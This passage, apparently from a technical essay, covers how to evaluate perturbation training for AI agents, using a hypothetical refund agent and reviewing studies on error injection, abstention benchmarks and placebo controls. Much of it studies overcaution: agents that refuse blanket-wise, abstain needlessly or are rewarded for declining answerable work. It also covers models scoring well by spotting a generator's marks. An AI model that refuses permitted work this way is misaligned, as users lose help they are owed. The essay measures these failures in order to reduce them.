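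Two further tests would be more informative. In the first, a tool returns a plain error, and the agent has to find, unprompted, another tool that can do the same job. In the second, no tool fails, but the task is impossible because the user's question lacks a necessary detail. An agent that uses error messages as its cue to refuse would refuse too often in the first test and too rarely in the second. Lv and colleagues gave both tests to agents with ordinary training but report no results on either for agents trained with Perturbation-Augmented Fine-Tuning.

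### Leaving out one type at a time

A developer with several types of perturbation can leave one out of the training data, train the agent, test it on that type, and repeat this for each type. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) did this in *World Models Dream of Success*, a study of models that predict the outcome of a robot's actions. Such models tend to predict success even for actions that fail.

The researchers took successful demonstrations and altered the robot's movements, for example by loosening its grip or tilting its wrist. They ran each altered movement in a simulator and labelled it by what happened, which gave 242 failures and 580 successes. The successes work like sham perturbations, because they contain the generator's edit but don't lead to failure. When the researchers instead labelled all the altered movements as failures, the model became much worse at telling good actions from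 bad. The average difference between its ratings of successful and failing actions was 0.103, compared with 0.282 when the labels were right.

The next table shows how often the model rated failing actions as likely to succeed when their type of failure was missing from the altered movements used for training. It combines two groups of failures and omits a fifth type, which had only seven failures.

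| Type left out | Failures tested | Before retraining | Retrained, first run | Retrained, second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak grip | 56 | 71% | 36% | 29% |
| Early release | 67 | 72% | 33% | 40% |
| Shaking at contact | 32 | 72% | 56% | 63% |
| Tilted wrist | 57 | 68% | 72% | 72% |

Four models trained on all the types made this mistake on 17 to 29% of the failures, but they had seen those failures in training. By comparison, models tested on weak grips or early releases without having trained on that type did fairly well. Perhaps training on either type helps with the other, since the robot loses hold of the object in both. Training on the other types did not help with a tilted wrist, which an average across failure types would have hidden.

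The test has two weaknesses. Some of the demonstrations used to create the failure type left out of training were still in the training data, altered in other ways. The test also includes only failures, so a model that began rating every action lower would appear to improve too.

For the refund agent, the types would be the reasons to withhold payment. If the agent did poorly on refunds to a stranger's account, that wouldn't prove it relies on "null", because incomplete edits in training could have the same effect.

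### Letting real software produce the fault

An evaluator can choose what breaks and let the software produce the error. Kaynar and colleagues built a testbed for this, RetryRealistic, in which agents work with real files, real databases, a local web server and a restricted command line. In three of its nine fault types, the system itself produces the error. For example, the researchers remove the permission to read a file before the run starts, and the operating system denies access with its own error message. In the other six, a program returns the message the real component would have returned, such as "database is locked".

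The faults also behave realistically when the agent retries. Timeouts, network errors and locked databases clear up half the time, while a missing file stays missing. A fixed set of damaged records can't test this, and an agent trained on one might learn that checking again never helps.

The content a fault leaves for the agent to read strongly affects how often the agent asserts a wrong answer. In one experiment, Kaynar and colleagues kept the failing tool call the same and changed only what it returned. Agents asserted a wrong answer in 35.2% of runs when they received misleading partial data, 19.8% when they received an empty result and 16.0% when the tool explicitly reported that the data were unavailable. If the shop's generator writes "unavailable" into its damaged records instead of leaving a gap, it trains the agent on the easier problem.

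Realistic faults sometimes don't occur, or occur without changing anything. In 118 of the 2,100 runs, the agent never made the tool call that would have triggered the fault. In 84 (27%) of the 307 runs where a partial-data fault did occur, it had no effect, for instance because the tool had returned a single row and there was nothing to cut. An evaluator who labelled runs by the intended fault would mark a perfect agent as careless in all 84, even though the evidence was intact. Labels should come from a log of what the agent read.

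The shop could disconnect the scanner in a copy of the warehouse system and process some returns. The shop's own software would then produce the incomplete records, with their usual wording, layout and timestamps.

### Errors that a model makes itself

A generator can reproduce real errors almost perfectly and still fail to prepare a model for them. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) tried to teach models to notice mistakes in their own written reasoning. They took the idea from work on a self-driving car that drifted towards the edge of its lane after being trained only on good driving. Its developers fixed this by shifting the camera's view during training and teaching the car to steer back.

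Wu and colleagues trained three small models from the Qwen2.5, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 families, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, to multiply four-digit numbers and solve 4×4 Sudoku puzzles. They wrote out correct solutions step by step, then added errors to 20% of them, with one to four errors each. At each error, they inserted a wrong step and the words "Ah! I made a mistake" before the correct step. Training rewarded the models for predicting the announcement and the correction, but not the wrong step.

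In the test, the model continued a solution that had been cut off just after its first error. The error came either from the injector or from a sibling model, which had the same starting point but trained only on correct solutions. The model was counted as recognising the error if it said in its next step that there was a mistake, and as correcting it if the step after that was right.

On multiplication, Gemma recognised 83% of the injected errors but only 20% of the errors its sibling model made. On Sudoku, Qwen's recognition rate fell from 94% to 8%. Qwen did best on multiplication, where its recognition rate fell from 100% to 78%, but its correction rate fell from 99% to 40%. Error injection raised the share of correct final answers by less than 5 points on multiplication. On Sudoku, it raised the share by about 10 points for Qwen and Llama but did not raise it for Gemma.

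#### Why coverage was not enough

In multiplication, the injector could reproduce nearly all the real errors tested, which is evidence against the obvious explanation that the injected errors were unrealistic. Wu and colleagues had designed the injected errors after studying the mistakes of trained models. To check the match, they took 100 solutions in which a sibling had made an error, went back to the point just before it, and drew 10,000 errors from the injector. The injector produced the sibling's exact wrong step at least once for 95.3% of Qwen's errors, 99.0% of Gemma's and 96.0% of Llama's. For 70% of Qwen's errors, it produced that step in more than 15% of draws.

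The coverage test looks only at points where the sibling made an error. Let $c$ be the solution so far and $x'$ a wrong next step. The injector produces the pair $(c, x')$ with probability $q(c)\,q(x'\mid c)$, and the sibling produces it with probability $p(c)\,p(x'\mid c)$. The test compares $q(x'\mid c)$ with $p(x'\mid c)$, but not $q(c)$ with $p(c)$. These last two can be very different, because the injector picks the location of an error at random, while a model makes errors at steps that are difficult for it. Most injected errors therefore fall at points where the model would have been right.

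This difference could hurt a model in two ways. First, it could learn a form of signature detection, flagging a mistake whenever the last step was improbable. A model usually assigns a low probability to an injected error, because it would have written something else at that point. This rule would miss the model's own errors, and probably its sibling's, because the model assigns those steps a high probability.

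The other explanation is a gap in ability. A model has to redo the sum to see that 9,872 + 86,380 is not 106,252. If it made the error because it handles that carry badly, it will probably make it again when checking. Wu and colleagues favour an explanation of this kind, in which the errors depend on context and the training didn't match that context. They also found that when a model announced a mistake but failed to correct it, it almost always repeated the same wrong step.

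Sudoku seems to count against the second explanation, because recognition collapsed even though checking whether a move breaks a rule is much easier than finding a good move. The researchers chose the puzzle for that reason. But only half of the injected Sudoku errors broke a rule. The other half filled a cell that still had several possible numbers, which is harder to spot. If the siblings mostly made errors of the second kind, the different mix of errors could explain part of the fall in recognition. The coverage check didn't include Sudoku.

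A sham perturbation could separate the two explanations. An evaluator would insert a correct step that the model can easily verify, but word it so unusually that the model assigns it a low probability. A model that reacts to improbable steps would report a mistake, while one that only has trouble with certain sums would not. Testing the model on an unrelated model's errors wouldn't help, because both explanations predict that it would detect more of those than of its own. Wu and colleagues did not count how often models reported mistakes where there were none, so their results can't separate the explanations.

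Another attempt used language models to write more realistic errors. The generated text often included an admission of the mistake, which would have made the errors very easy to spot.

These experiments give reason for caution about long tasks, in which an agent has to question its own earlier conclusions. They are less relevant to an order record that a warehouse scanner left incomplete, because that fault is unrelated to what the agent finds difficult. The models were also tiny by current standards, and a stronger one may check its own work far better.

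### Real bugs among correct code

Researchers working on software bugs met the same problem earlier, and their results show how a fall in score can have two unrelated causes. Real bugs are scarce, so they trained detectors on correct programs with bugs inserted, such as a wrong variable name. The detectors were over 90% accurate on new programs with inserted bugs, but on real code less than 10% of their alarms were correct.

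He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev (2022), in *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors*, reproduced the fall in two steps. They first replaced the inserted bugs in the test set with real ones from GitHub. Recall, the share of bugs the detector finds, fell by 56%, while precision, the share of alarms that are correct, fell by 7%. They then added a large amount of correct code, because real programs contain few bugs, and precision dropped to 3%.

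The loss of recall shows that the detector was missing real bugs. The collapse in precision would have happened even if real and inserted bugs had been identical. If a fraction $\pi$ of records are faulty, the share of cautious acts that are justified is

$$\frac{\pi\,w(1,0)}{\pi\,w(1,0)+(1-\pi)\,w(0,0)}.$$

Suppose the refund agent holds back on 90% of faulty records and 5% of sound ones. If half of all records are faulty, 95% of the records it holds back on are faulty. If one in 200 is faulty, that share falls to 8%, although the agent treats each kind of record exactly as before. Evaluators should compare $w(1,0)$ and $w(0,0)$ between test sets, since neither depends on how common faults are.

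He and colleagues propose training in two phases. For bugs with a wrong variable, the first phase uses about 147,000 correct functions, each with a copy that contains an inserted bug. The second uses 626 real bugs among about 119,000 correct functions, and its loss for classifying a function is

$$-(1-p)^2\log p,$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gives the right label. At $p=0.99$ the first factor is 0.0001, so the many easy functions hardly affect training, and the few difficult ones dominate. Detectors trained this way were about as precise on current open-source code as on the researchers' test set, or at least much closer than before. Omitting either phase, or merging the two, gave worse results.

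The researchers found the real bugs by searching each program's history for changes that fixed the kinds of error their generator could insert. The sample therefore includes only types of bug they already knew about, and only bugs that somebody had noticed and fixed. The same search would work for a shop that keeps a history of its records.

Failures that arise when a robot's control program runs normally don't always make better training data than failures produced by altering the robot's movements. Xu and colleagues compared 140 failures of each kind. After training on the altered movements, the ratings of successful and failing actions differed by 0.124, compared with 0.014 after training on the natural failures. But the test also used altered movements, which favoured training on them, so it doesn't show which training would work better on a robot in ordinary use.

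### A detector that did transfer

Training on artificial errors can teach a model to catch real ones, as it did for the peer-review detectors in *HalluPeer*. After changing the generator, Lin and colleagues also tested on genuine mistakes. Annotators searched 1,161 real reviews from a machine-learning conference and found 20 claims that the paper under review didn't support. A detector trained only on artificial errors in reviews from a different conference caught all 20. No language model had inserted these errors, so the detector can't have caught them by recognising the generator's prose.

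The detector also had a false alarm rate of 22.1%. If that rate is per review, and the 20 errors were in separate reviews, it flagged about 250 sound reviews along with the 20 faulty ones. Still, a detector that flagged 22.1% of reviews at random would have almost no chance of catching every error. In the notation of the four conditions, $w(1,0)$ is 1.00 and $w(0,0)$ is 0.22, a difference of 0.78. But 20 errors is a small sample, and a detector that catches 84% of real errors would still catch all 20 about 3% of the time.

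Several things may have helped. The false claims ranged from wrong numbers to exaggeration, and each was inserted in a real review. The detector could also check claims against the paper, an independent source. Finally, the mistakes it had to find were made by human reviewers, and a model has no particular reason to miss the same errors they do, whereas the models of Wu and colleagues had to find errors that they were likely to make themselves. The refund agent's task of comparing an order record with a warehouse log is more like the peer-review task, so there is reason for some optimism about that agent.

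Some false alarms occurred because reviewers repeated exaggerated claims from the paper they were reviewing. The detector picked up the exaggeration but could not distinguish the paper's claims from the reviewer's own. An artificial test set without such quotations would not reveal this weakness.

### Collecting natural failures

Natural failures are rare and tend to cluster. Xu and colleagues ran their robot's control program 8,000 times and got 238 failures, 62% of which came from two of the ten tasks. If one order record in 200 lacks the evidence for a refund, the shop has to check about 20,000 records to find 100 like it. If the agent withholds the refund on 60 of those, the true rate at which it withholds refunds in such cases could easily be 10 percentage points above or below 60%. The error could be larger if most of the failures come from a single scanner.

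The shop could collect them as follows.

1. Save every record exactly as the agent read it. Staff often correct a record later, and the corrected version no longer shows what was missing. The shop also needs a copy of the rest of the database from that moment, because a new version of the agent may look up things that the old one didn't.
2. Search for later corrections, such as a return scan that someone added after the refund decision, a reversed payment or a complaint from a customer.
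3. Have staff check a random sample of other records too. Corrections reveal only the failures that somebody noticed, and the agent's own caution may have brought some of them to light.
4. Ask two people to decide, from the saved material alone, whether the evidence supported a refund. They shouldn't know what the agent did or how the case ended. A parcel may have been in the warehouse all along, but the agent was still wrong to pay if nothing it could read showed this.
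5. Match each failure with a sound record from the same day and for a similar product. These matched records give a realistic estimate of $w(0,0)$.
6. Sort the failures by cause. If developers later train on some of them, they should keep whole causes for testing, so that records from one broken scanner don't end up in both sets.

Natural failures can also have identifying marks. Records from the broken scanner might all carry the same branch code, which an agent trained on earlier breakdowns could have learned to recognise. Researchers can check for such marks with the same classifier they used to search the training data.

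### What a lower score proves

Suppose the agent holds back on 95% of the generator's damaged records but only 60% of the natural failures. The usual test then overstates how well the agent will protect the shop, but the difference isn't enough to conclude that the agent detects signatures. The natural failures may involve reasons for caution that training never covered, or gaps that are harder to see. Some may be mislabeled, and in others the agent may have found the missing fact elsewhere and been right to pay.

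The evaluator can isolate the signature's effect by adding "null" to copies of the natural failures, which leaves their evidence as incomplete as before, and removing it from copies of the generator's records. The table gives three hypothetical results.

| | Natural failures | Natural failures with "null" added | Generator's records | Generator's records with "null" removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
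| The signature explains the gap | 60% | 94% | 95% | 61% |
| Something else explains it | 60% | 61% | 95% | 94% |
| Both contribute | 60% | 78% | 95% | 77% |

In the second row, the agent could still be reacting to a mark other than "null". To test for this, the evaluator can run the whole generator on the natural failures without restoring any evidence. If the agent's caution doesn't change, the remaining gap probably comes from the cases themselves, and comparing results by cause may show which ones. For example, the agent might hold back on 90% of the records with a missing return field but only 20% of those with the wrong bank account, which would suggest that the training data doesn't cover the second kind well enough.

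If the agent holds back on 95% of natural failures, the same rate as on generated ones, it doesn't need marks left by the generator to be cautious in those cases. But if all the natural failures came from one offline scanner, the result covers only that kind of breakdown.

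## Telling targeted caution from blanket refusal and from side effects of training

Training can make an agent more cautious on natural failures without teaching it to use the evidence or to spot the generator's marks. The agent may hold back more often on all records, good or bad. Or the training may have had a general benefit that almost any other disturbance of the data would also have produced. Developers can detect blanket refusal by counting how often the agent is needlessly cautious on good records. Side effects of training are harder to rule out, because developers have to train a second agent for comparison.

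### Hits and false caution

Let the hit rate $H$ be the share of records with missing or wrong evidence on which the agent holds back, and let the false-caution rate $F$ be the same share for sound records. For records without the "null", these are $w(1,0)$ and $w(0,0)$. Statisticians call the difference $H-F$ Youden's $J$, but we write it as $H-F$ because $J$ already stands for the unrelated interaction of the four conditions. An agent that ignores the evidence scores zero, whether it always pays, never pays or tosses a coin.

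Suppose the shop can choose between a strict agent, which holds back on 99% of faulty records and 40% of sound ones, and a selective agent, which holds back on 85% of faulty records and 5% of sound ones. The strict agent would score higher on a test that contained only faulty records, but its $H-F$ is 0.59, compared with 0.80 for the selective agent. If one record in 200 is faulty, the strict agent stops about seven more bad refunds in every 10,000 requests than the selective agent does, and holds up about 3,480 more good ones.

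Signal detection theory separates two reasons for such a difference. It assumes that each record produces some amount of suspicion, which varies from record to record along a bell curve. The curve for faulty records sits higher than the one for sound records, and the agent holds back when suspicion passes a threshold. The sensitivity $d'$ is the distance between the centres of the curves in standard deviations, and the criterion $c$ is the position of the threshold relative to their midpoint:

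$$d' = z(H)-z(F), \qquad c=-\tfrac12\big[z(H)+z(F)\big].$$

The function $z$ converts a proportion into standard deviations, so $z(0.5)=0$ and $z(0.975)\approx1.96$. A negative $c$ means that the agent holds back readily.

| Agent | $H$ | $F$ | $H-F$ | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.59 | 2.58 | −1.04 |
| Selective | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 2.68 | 0.30 |

By this measure, the two agents tell good records from bad ones almost equally well and differ almost entirely in their thresholds. If the developers could raise the strict agent's threshold until it held back on only 5% of sound records, it would still catch about 83% of the faulty ones. So $H-F$ is more useful for choosing which agent to deploy as it stands, while $d'$ better shows whether training improved an agent's judgement. However, $d'$ depends on the two curves having the same width, which a single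 pair of rates can't confirm.

An observed rate of 0 or 1 makes $z$ infinite. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a study of how a model judges damaged buildings, uses a common correction that adds 0.5 to the count and 1 to the total. With this correction, an agent that catches 40 of 40 faulty records has a hit rate of 0.988. If every agent catches nearly every faulty record, differences in $d'$ reflect only their false alarms, as *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) notes of its own results.

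Training can change only a model's threshold for acting. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked language models whether it was wise to use a given tool in a given situation, such as a humidifier in a very dry or a dangerously wet room. They found that shifting the models' internal activity in one direction made them readier to act, then trained four models to imitate their own shifted copies. The threshold moved with no significant change in sensitivity, and the shift carried over to six other benchmarks. Accuracy rose for models that had been too reluctant to act and fell for those that had been too ready. Training can therefore improve a score without making the model better at distinguishing the cases.

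The hit rate can also make a better model look worse. Liu and colleagues calculated both measures for the agents in AgentAbstain. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, $d'$ rose from 1.37 to 1.78 and $c$ rose from 0.13 to 0.47, a shift towards acting. From those figures, we can calculate that the newer model held back on about 66% of the tasks that called for it, down from 71%, but also held back unnecessarily on only about 9% of the other tasks, down from 21%.

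### What abstention benchmarks count

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known test of whether language models decline to answer. It combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, including questions with false premises, missing details or no known answer. Kirichenko and colleagues also measured the share of abstentions that were justified, but because it was generally high in the 20 models they tested, they mainly reported the hit rate, which is the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains. That made sense for those models, but it would be a poor way to assess an agent that has just been trained to be cautious, because the agent may have raised its hit rate by abstaining on every question.

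Larger models did hardly any better. Two models with extra training in reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they came from, even on maths and science. The benchmark includes answerable questions, but *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) notes that it doesn't separate questions nobody could answer from questions that are merely too hard for the model. Kirichenko and colleagues made the unanswerable questions in three of the datasets by deleting everything before the final question of an exam problem, so a model trained on similar deletions could score well by abstaining whenever a question is short.

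Two later papers also link reasoning to worse abstention. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) finds that reasoning models are worse at abstaining than their non-reasoning counterparts. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tests models that plan for robots and reports abstention rates from 9.2% to 39.0%. More reasoning effort lowered the rates in the GPT-5.4 family. The models abstained in 41.3% of cases where the object in the instruction was missing, but in only 2.6% of cases where several objects fitted the description.

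A model can also abstain on almost every question. *FinCutBench* (2026) has four-option questions about finance from January to September 2026. GPT-6-Astra answered 53.8% correctly when it had to choose. Given an "I don't know" option, it abstained on 96.4% and answered 98.4% of the rest correctly. Guessing would have scored about 25%, so the model evidently had useful information about many of the questions it declined, but its threshold for answering was extremely high.

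### Abstaining because the option is there

The way a test offers abstention changes how often models use it. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave three models logic problems with the answer choices "True" and "False", then added "Unknown" as a third choice. The models chose "Unknown" 34.5% of the time, even though every problem had a definite answer, and average accuracy fell by 19.8 points. Replacing "Unknown" with a random word such as "Cerulean" changed the abstention rate by at most 6.2 points. One model's output described using "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty".

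When Ling and colleagues removed the extra option, the models answered about 66% of the abandoned problems correctly, compared with 50% expected by chance. If a model either solves a problem or guesses, this means it could solve only about a third of them. Many of the abstentions therefore probably reflected real uncertainty, which the extra option let the models express. The models also chose "Unknown" far more often on problems where it was the right answer. The effect was much weaker in larger models and almost disappeared on ordinary multiple-choice questions.

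*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) found that adding a "none" option to multiple-choice questions reduced wrong answers to unanswerable questions in all eleven models, but increased needless abstention in ten. If the shop gives its agent a new "refer to a colleague" tool at the same time as perturbation training, it won't know which of the two made the agent more cautious. So the test needs to give the agents from before and after training the same tools and instructions, and also keep the surface cues that trigger refusals fixed.

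### How training produces blanket refusal

The simplest way to teach caution is to pair unanswerable questions with the reply "I don't know". Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) warn in *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* that training on this reply without any reasoning can teach a model to give it to every question. For one comparison model, they therefore collected written reasoning to go with each abstention, and trained the model on about 23,000 unanswerable and 57,000 answerable maths problems.

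The reasoning did not prevent the problem. Li and colleagues compared this model with one trained to judge which of two pieces of reasoning was more trustworthy. The model trained on abstentions had the higher F1 score for abstaining, but its accuracy on answerable questions was 76.7%, compared with 85.2% for the other model. When the prompt encouraged abstention, these accuracies fell to 68.1% and 84.0%. A large increase in correct abstentions can raise F1 despite many needless refusals.

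Rewards can push in the same direction even when they look balanced. Park, Cho and Lee (2026), in *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training*, train one model in two roles, a searcher that collects documents and a generator that answers from them. The generator earns 1 for a correct answer when the documents contain enough evidence, 1 for abstaining when they don't, and nothing otherwise. Let $p$ be the chance that the evidence is sufficient, given what the generator can see, and $a$ its chance of answering correctly if it is. Answering earns $pa$ on average and abstaining earns $1-p$, so abstaining pays better whenever

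$$p < \frac{1}{1+a}.$$

The cutoff is 0.5 for a generator that gets every answerable question right. It rises to 0.67 if the generator gets only half of them right, so the reward can favour abstaining even when the evidence is probably sufficient.

Park and colleagues counter this with hard but answerable cases, made by mixing irrelevant documents into sufficient evidence. Removing these cases made the generator abstain more often during training when it should have answered. It also lowered Qwen3-8B's average score on seven question-answering benchmarks from 47.2 to 44.6. The model could not abstain in that test, so the drop came from answering messy questions less well. The shop's equivalent would be a valid return that takes some work to find, perhaps among several cancelled scans. A sham perturbation is too easy because it leaves the return field in its usual place.

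Developers can also set a limit on false refusals before they train. Yin (2026), in *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists*, set the limit at 10% in a study of whether Qwen2.5-14B would act on flawed causal claims. In the prompts, the model was told to act on an analysis and was not invited to check whether the evidence supported the conclusion. Training raised correct refusals on 40 flawed cases from 25% to 100% and lowered false refusals on 281 sound claims from 8.9% to 1.1%. Blanket refusal can't explain this result, because it would have raised false refusals too.

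The low rate of false refusals is less certain than it looks, because 276 of the 281 sound claims resembled the training data. An automatic judge also counted the false refusals, and it was unreliable on this material. It rated 56.2% of another model's responses to flawed claims as correct, whereas language-model raters that were not told which model they were scoring accepted 5.0%.

### Noticing that something is missing, and acting on it

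A low hit rate can mean that the agent doesn't notice the missing evidence, or that it notices and goes ahead anyway. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, measured the two steps separately. A second language model read the written reasoning and recorded whether it mentioned the missing information. In a sample of 200 abstentions, human annotators found that the model had always mentioned it, so

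$$H = P(\text{notices}) \times P(\text{abstains} \mid \text{notices}).$$

Gu and colleagues then trained two models on maths problems with missing premises. In one version, plain reinforcement learning, the reward depended only on the final response. In the other, Judge-Then-Solve, the model first had to write whether the question was answerable, and stop if it wasn't. The table gives percentages.

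| Model and training | Notices | Abstains | Abstains once it notices | Abstains on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, untrained | 45.3 | 18.6 | 41.1 | 0.0 |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 64.7 | 52.7 | 81.4 | 0.6 |
| Judge-Then-Solve | 88.7 | 88.5 | 99.8 | 7.6 |
| Qwen3-30B, untrained | 52.9 | 21.1 | 40.0 | 0.0 |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 69.4 | 63.6 | 91.7 | 1.0 |
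| Judge-Then-Solve | 72.9 | 72.4 | 99.3 | 5.3 |

Before training, both models still answered in about 60% of the cases where their reasoning mentioned the gap. Judge-Then-Solve almost eliminated this behaviour, but that is partly by design, because the reward penalises any model that writes "unanswerable" and then carries on.

For the DeepSeek model, $H-F$ rose from 0.52 with plain reinforcement learning to 0.81 with Judge-Then-Solve, but $d'$ (last column) was about 2.6 in both cases. A lower threshold for abstaining could therefore account for the whole improvement. For Qwen, $H-F$ rose only from 0.63 to 0.67, and $d'$ fell from about 2.7 to 2.2. These $d'$ values are rough because false caution is so close to zero that a few extra abstentions change them a lot.

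The shop can use this split to decide what to fix. If the agent mentions the missing return field in its reasoning but pays anyway, more damaged records won't help much unless training also rewards stopping. If it never mentions the field, it needs practice reading records. The shop can't always tell from the written reasoning which case applies, because an agent may notice a gap without writing about it.

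### Why a refusal and a question need separate scores

Counting hits and false caution does not distinguish more useful cautious acts from less useful ones. In *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models on word problems with a missing premise, using ACA-RL, a method that gives each kind of response its own reward.

| Response to a missing premise | Reward |
|---|---|
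| Asks for the missing fact | 1.0 |
| Gives a formula that contains the unknown quantity | 0.6 |
| Declines to answer | 0.3 |
| Gives a definite answer and states the assumption behind it | −0.3 |
| Invents the missing fact without saying so | −1.0 |

Asking a question earns the highest reward because it can lead to the missing fact. A conditional answer at least gives the user something useful. If every kind of refusal earned the same reward, training would not encourage the model to do more than say "I don't know". Even under ACA-RL, refusals appeared early in training, while questions and conditional answers increased more slowly.

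Tong and colleagues compared ACA-RL with training that rewards only "I don't know" on unanswerable problems. On one set of unanswerable problems, the model trained to refuse had the higher refusal score, 95.2 against 91.3. On a scale that also gives credit for asking and for conditional answers, ACA-RL scored higher, 51.5 against 45.7. This scale favours ACA-RL because it uses the same categories as ACA-RL's reward. The results on ordinary maths problems don't have this bias. On those, the model trained to refuse scored 88.0%, ACA-RL 91.5%, and a model trained only on answerable problems 93.9%.

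In shorter runs, raising the share of missing-premise problems in the training data from 10% to 50% increased the score on those problems from 28.3 to 53.2 but lowered accuracy on ordinary problems from 92.5% to 82.1%. Tong and colleagues chose 30%, about the same share as *Abstain-R1* (2026) uses for unanswerable questions.

For refunds, an evaluator should report $H$ and $F$ separately for each kind of cautious act, because needless caution does different amounts of harm. A needless look at the warehouse log takes seconds and a needless question takes a minute of the customer's time, but a needless refusal may cost the customer the refund. Stating an assumption, such as that the parcel arrived, counts as caution only if the agent then waits, because the money is gone once the agent pays.

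### When the wrong regions worked as well as the right ones

Even when an agent has more hits and less false caution, the improvement may not come from what the training was meant to teach. The clearest example is in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020). Visual question answering (VQA) means answering questions about an image. Models often give the most common answer for that type of question without using the image. The VQA-CPv2 dataset reveals this because the common answers differ between its training and test questions.

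Two methods, HINT and SCR, were meant to make models look at the right part of the image. Both start from a measure of how strongly an answer $a$ depends on an image region $v_i$, given the image $I$ and the question $Q$:

$$S(a,v_i)=\big(\nabla_{v_i}P(a\mid I,Q)\big)^{\!\top}\mathbf 1.$$

HINT and SCR measure a region's effect on an answer by adding up how much the answer's probability would change with each number describing the region. HINT penalises a model if its ranking of regions by this measure differs from a ranking based on where people looked. SCR penalises it if an unimportant region affects the correct answer more than an important one. Both methods raised test accuracy by eight or nine points, apparently because the models now used the image.

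Shrestha and colleagues repeated the training with the wrong regions. In one version they reversed the human ratings, so the model learned to depend on regions people had ignored. In two others they gave each region a random importance, which they set once in one version and redrew on every pass through the data in the other. The table gives test accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs.

| Regions the model learned to use | HINT | SCR |
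|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 40.1 | 40.1 |
| Relevant | 48.2 | 49.1 |
| Irrelevant | 48.0 | 49.2 |
| Random, drawn once | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Random, redrawn in every pass | 48.1 | 49.2 |

The versions of each method did not differ significantly from one another, but all of them differed from the ordinarily trained model. Any two versions of one method were both right or both wrong on 89 to 97% of the test questions, compared with 81 to 86% for a version and the ordinarily trained model.

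The gain seems to have come from disrupting what the model had learned about common answers. Accuracy on the training questions fell from 84.0% to between 69.6% and 75.9%. On VQAv2, where the common answers are similar in training and testing, accuracy on new questions fell from 64.4% to between 59.1% and 61.5%. A model that had learned to use the image should not have become worse on either set of questions.

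Shrestha and colleagues then tried a disturbance that involved no image regions at all. They added a term to the loss that pushed the score of every possible answer towards zero, whether the answer was right or wrong:

$$L=\text{BCE}(P,\text{correct answers})+\text{BCE}(P,\mathbf 0).$$

BCE is binary cross-entropy, a standard measure of error. Applying the extra term to a fixed 1% of the training data gave 48.9%, as good as the methods that needed human annotations.

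Training on relevant regions had some effect on which regions the models relied on. The region that mattered most to a correct answer was among the three most relevant ones in 29.8% of cases for HINT and 19.8% for SCR, more than in the other versions. This made no difference to test accuracy.

### A placebo for perturbation training

The same could happen to the shop's agent. Training on odd-looking records might weaken a habit of paying whenever a customer asks, whatever the edits were. Comparing it with an agent trained on clean data can't rule this out. NoisyAgent's control, for instance, was trained without noise, and training with noise also raised scores on clean tests, so part of the benefit may have been general.

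A placebo is a twin agent that gets the same amount of training, but on perturbations unrelated to the right action.

1. Start from the same model and use the same number of records, training steps and attempts per task, so that both agents cost the same to train.
2. Run the same generator, but have it delete a field that doesn't matter for refunds, such as the gift message. The edited records still end in "null".
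3. Keep every label correct. Since the evidence is intact, the right action on these records is to pay. To give the twin as many examples of caution, add requests from email addresses that aren't on the account, where the agent should ask who is writing. Edit half of these requests and half of the others, so that the edit says nothing about the right action.
4. Test both agents on clean pairs and natural failures. On records from the training generator, the main agent could win by recognising the "null", which its twin has learned to ignore.
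5. Repeat the training of both agents with several random seeds, because two runs on identical data can also differ.

A control trained on the damaged records with shuffled labels is easy to build, but the wrong labels can ruin it, and almost any training looks good next to a ruined control. Yin tried something close to this by pairing claims with the wrong answers. Yin expected the resulting model to stay near its starting point, but it refused 91.1% of the sound claims.

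The two datasets also have to contain the same amount of caution. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model to say "I don't know" either on questions it had got wrong or, as a control, on a random 30% of questions, then applied the same kind of reinforcement learning in both cases. On maths problems, the model with random labels answered 35% correctly and 26% incorrectly, while the one with targeted labels answered 21% correctly and 34% incorrectly. However, about 60% of the targeted labels were "I don't know", twice the share in the random set, and Jha and colleagues think this excess caused the worse result. The test also had only about 100 questions.

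With a fair placebo, the credit for the evidence is the difference between the twins:

$$\text{credit} = (H-F)_{\text{trained}}-(H-F)_{\text{placebo}}.$$

Suppose $H-F$ on clean pairs is 0.35 before training, 0.50 after placebo training and 0.80 after training on missing return fields. Placebo training accounts for 0.15 of the 0.45 gain, which leaves 0.30 for learning when a record supports a refund. With 200 sound and 200 faulty records, the margin of error on the 0.30 would be about 0.10, not counting differences between training runs.

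If the placebo gains as much as the trained agent, the shop may still want to keep the training because its refunds have become safer. But deleting gift messages would bring the same benefit, and the shop would have no reason to expect the agent to notice a new kind of missing evidence.

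## A full diagnosis worked through with numbers

Developers can't run every check at once, and some checks are hard to interpret without the results of others. This section therefore proposes an order for the checks and works through them for the refund agent. The procedure is not an established method, and all the figures for the shop are invented.

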